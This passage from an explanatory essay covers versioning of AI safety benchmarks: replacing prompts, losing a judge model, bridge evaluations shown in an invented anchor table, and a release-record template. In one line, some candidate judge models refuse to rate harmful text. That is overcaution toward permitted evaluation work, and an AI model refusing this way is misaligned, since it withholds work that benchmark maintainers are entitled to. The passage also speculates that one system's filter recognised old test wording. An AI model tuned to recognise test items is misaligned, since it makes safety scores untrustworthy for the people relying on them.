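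Overall scores would still not be comparable between versions. If Kaiyom and colleagues replaced the plain HarmBench requests with the ones that have added text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score would fall by 0.02 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 0.07, so no single correction could restore both. Some replacement will probably be necessary, since Kaiyom and colleagues already saw signs of saturation in the first version, where the best models scored high.

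Losing a judge model may force a change even sooner. In four of the five parts, the score is the average of ratings by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Some other candidates had refused to rate harmful text, and in one trial Claude 3.5 Sonnet successfully judged only 73% of the responses. Llama's weights are available to download, but GPT-4o is a hosted model that OpenAI can withdraw. If the publisher has stored each judge's ratings separately, it can recalculate the old scores from Llama's ratings alone and continue the series on that basis. If it has stored only the averages, the series in those four parts ends when GPT-4o is withdrawn. The fifth part, BBQ, could continue either way because it is multiple-choice and needs no judge.

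### Running the bridge

A publisher that has replaced prompts needs evidence that the old and new results belong in one series. The bridge evaluation that Zhu and colleagues propose can provide this evidence. It allows the results to be linked only if the scores of systems tested on both versions shift by about the same amount and their ranking is stable. The comparison can also show which pairs of systems swap ranks and whether any system's scores shift differently from the rest. The publisher should report this evidence with any linked series.

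Here is an invented bridge for a benchmark that has kept its categories but rewritten all 12,000 prompts:

| Anchor system | Old version | New version | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 2.1% | +1.1 |
| B | 1.4% | 4.4% | +3.0 |
| C | 1.8% | 2.7% | +0.9 |
| D | 2.5% | 3.6% | +1.1 |
| E | 4.0% | 5.0% | +1.0 |

Each shift has a standard error of roughly 0.2 points due to chance, so the shifts for A, C, D and E are consistent with one common value. System B's shift is not consistent with that value, and B drops from second place to fourth, perhaps because its safety filter recognised the old wording. Under the procedure, the two versions are therefore separate series. Treating B as an outlier and linking the versions through the other four systems would be risky, because a future system's score could shift as B's did.

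Zhu and colleagues don't say how close to equal the shifts must be. The publisher should therefore choose a tolerance before seeing the results, for instance that no anchor's shift may differ from the average shift by more than half a point.

A bridge is also valid only for the kind of system used to test it. If all the anchors were models without safety filters, the result can't justify linking the scores of complete products.

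### A release record

Yu and colleagues recommend that publishers lock and record every detail of a test so that others can reproduce it, and that benchmarks change repeatedly as communities report new harms. A publisher can do both by freezing everything within each version and keeping a written record of each change between versions.

Their list of what to lock is demanding. A name such as "GPT-4" is too vague, so testers should record the access point and date for a hosted model, or a checksum of the weights for a downloaded one. They should also keep the exact system prompts, scoring rules, judge versions and random seeds. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that such details matter for a safety grade because the benchmark treats a system as different after any change that affects its end-to-end workflow, even a new system prompt.

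The record below combines these requirements with the reporting list from Zhu and colleagues and adds entries on retirement and comparison. The examples describe an imaginary benchmark that adds a category for emotional reliance and replaces its self-harm prompts.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Number, release date and predecessor | 2.0, 1 March 2027, follows 1.0 |
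| Reason for the change | The fault or gap that prompted it | Self-harm prompts leaked; no test of emotional reliance |
| Status of the old version | Last date for decisions, last date for measurement, permitted uses | Decisions until 1 June 2027; trend measurement until the end of 2028 |
| Risk categories | Every category added, split, merged, redefined or moved | Emotional reliance added; 12 definitions unchanged |
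| Items | Number kept, dropped and new in each category | 11,000 kept; 1,000 self-harm prompts replaced; 1,000 new for emotional reliance |
| Judge | Exact models, rule for combining verdicts, error rates against human labels | Same three stored models as in 1.0; misses 5% of unsafe responses and flags 1% of safe ones |
| Test settings | System prompt, temperature, number of turns, tools, retries and budget | One prompt and one response; makers' default options |
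| Scoring rule | Formula, category weights and any reference system | Mean of 13 equal categories; 1.0 had 12 |
| Systems tested | Model alone or full product, exact version, access point or checksum, test dates | 15 products with their filters on, 4 to 20 January 2027 |
| Systems left out | Names and reasons | Two makers refused; one system withdrawn |
| Old models rerun | Which models, and on which parts | Nine systems from 1.0, on emotional reliance only |
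| Bridge | Anchors, size and range of shifts, changes in ranking, tolerance set in advance | Ten systems on both self-harm sets; shifts from +0.4 to +2.9 points; tolerance of 0.5 exceeded |
| Permitted comparisons | A verdict for each category and for the overall score | Eleven categories: yes. Self-harm and overall score: no. Emotional reliance: only for systems tested on 2.0 |
| Uncertainty | Interval for each score and for each claimed change | 95% intervals, from repeated runs and resampled prompts |
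| Known gaps | Harms, languages and settings that the version doesn't test | Long conversations, images, agents; English only |
| Stored material | Responses, item-level verdicts, each judge's ratings, software | All stored; verdicts public under code numbers |
| Next review | A date, and events that would bring it forward | March 2028, or on evidence of a leak |
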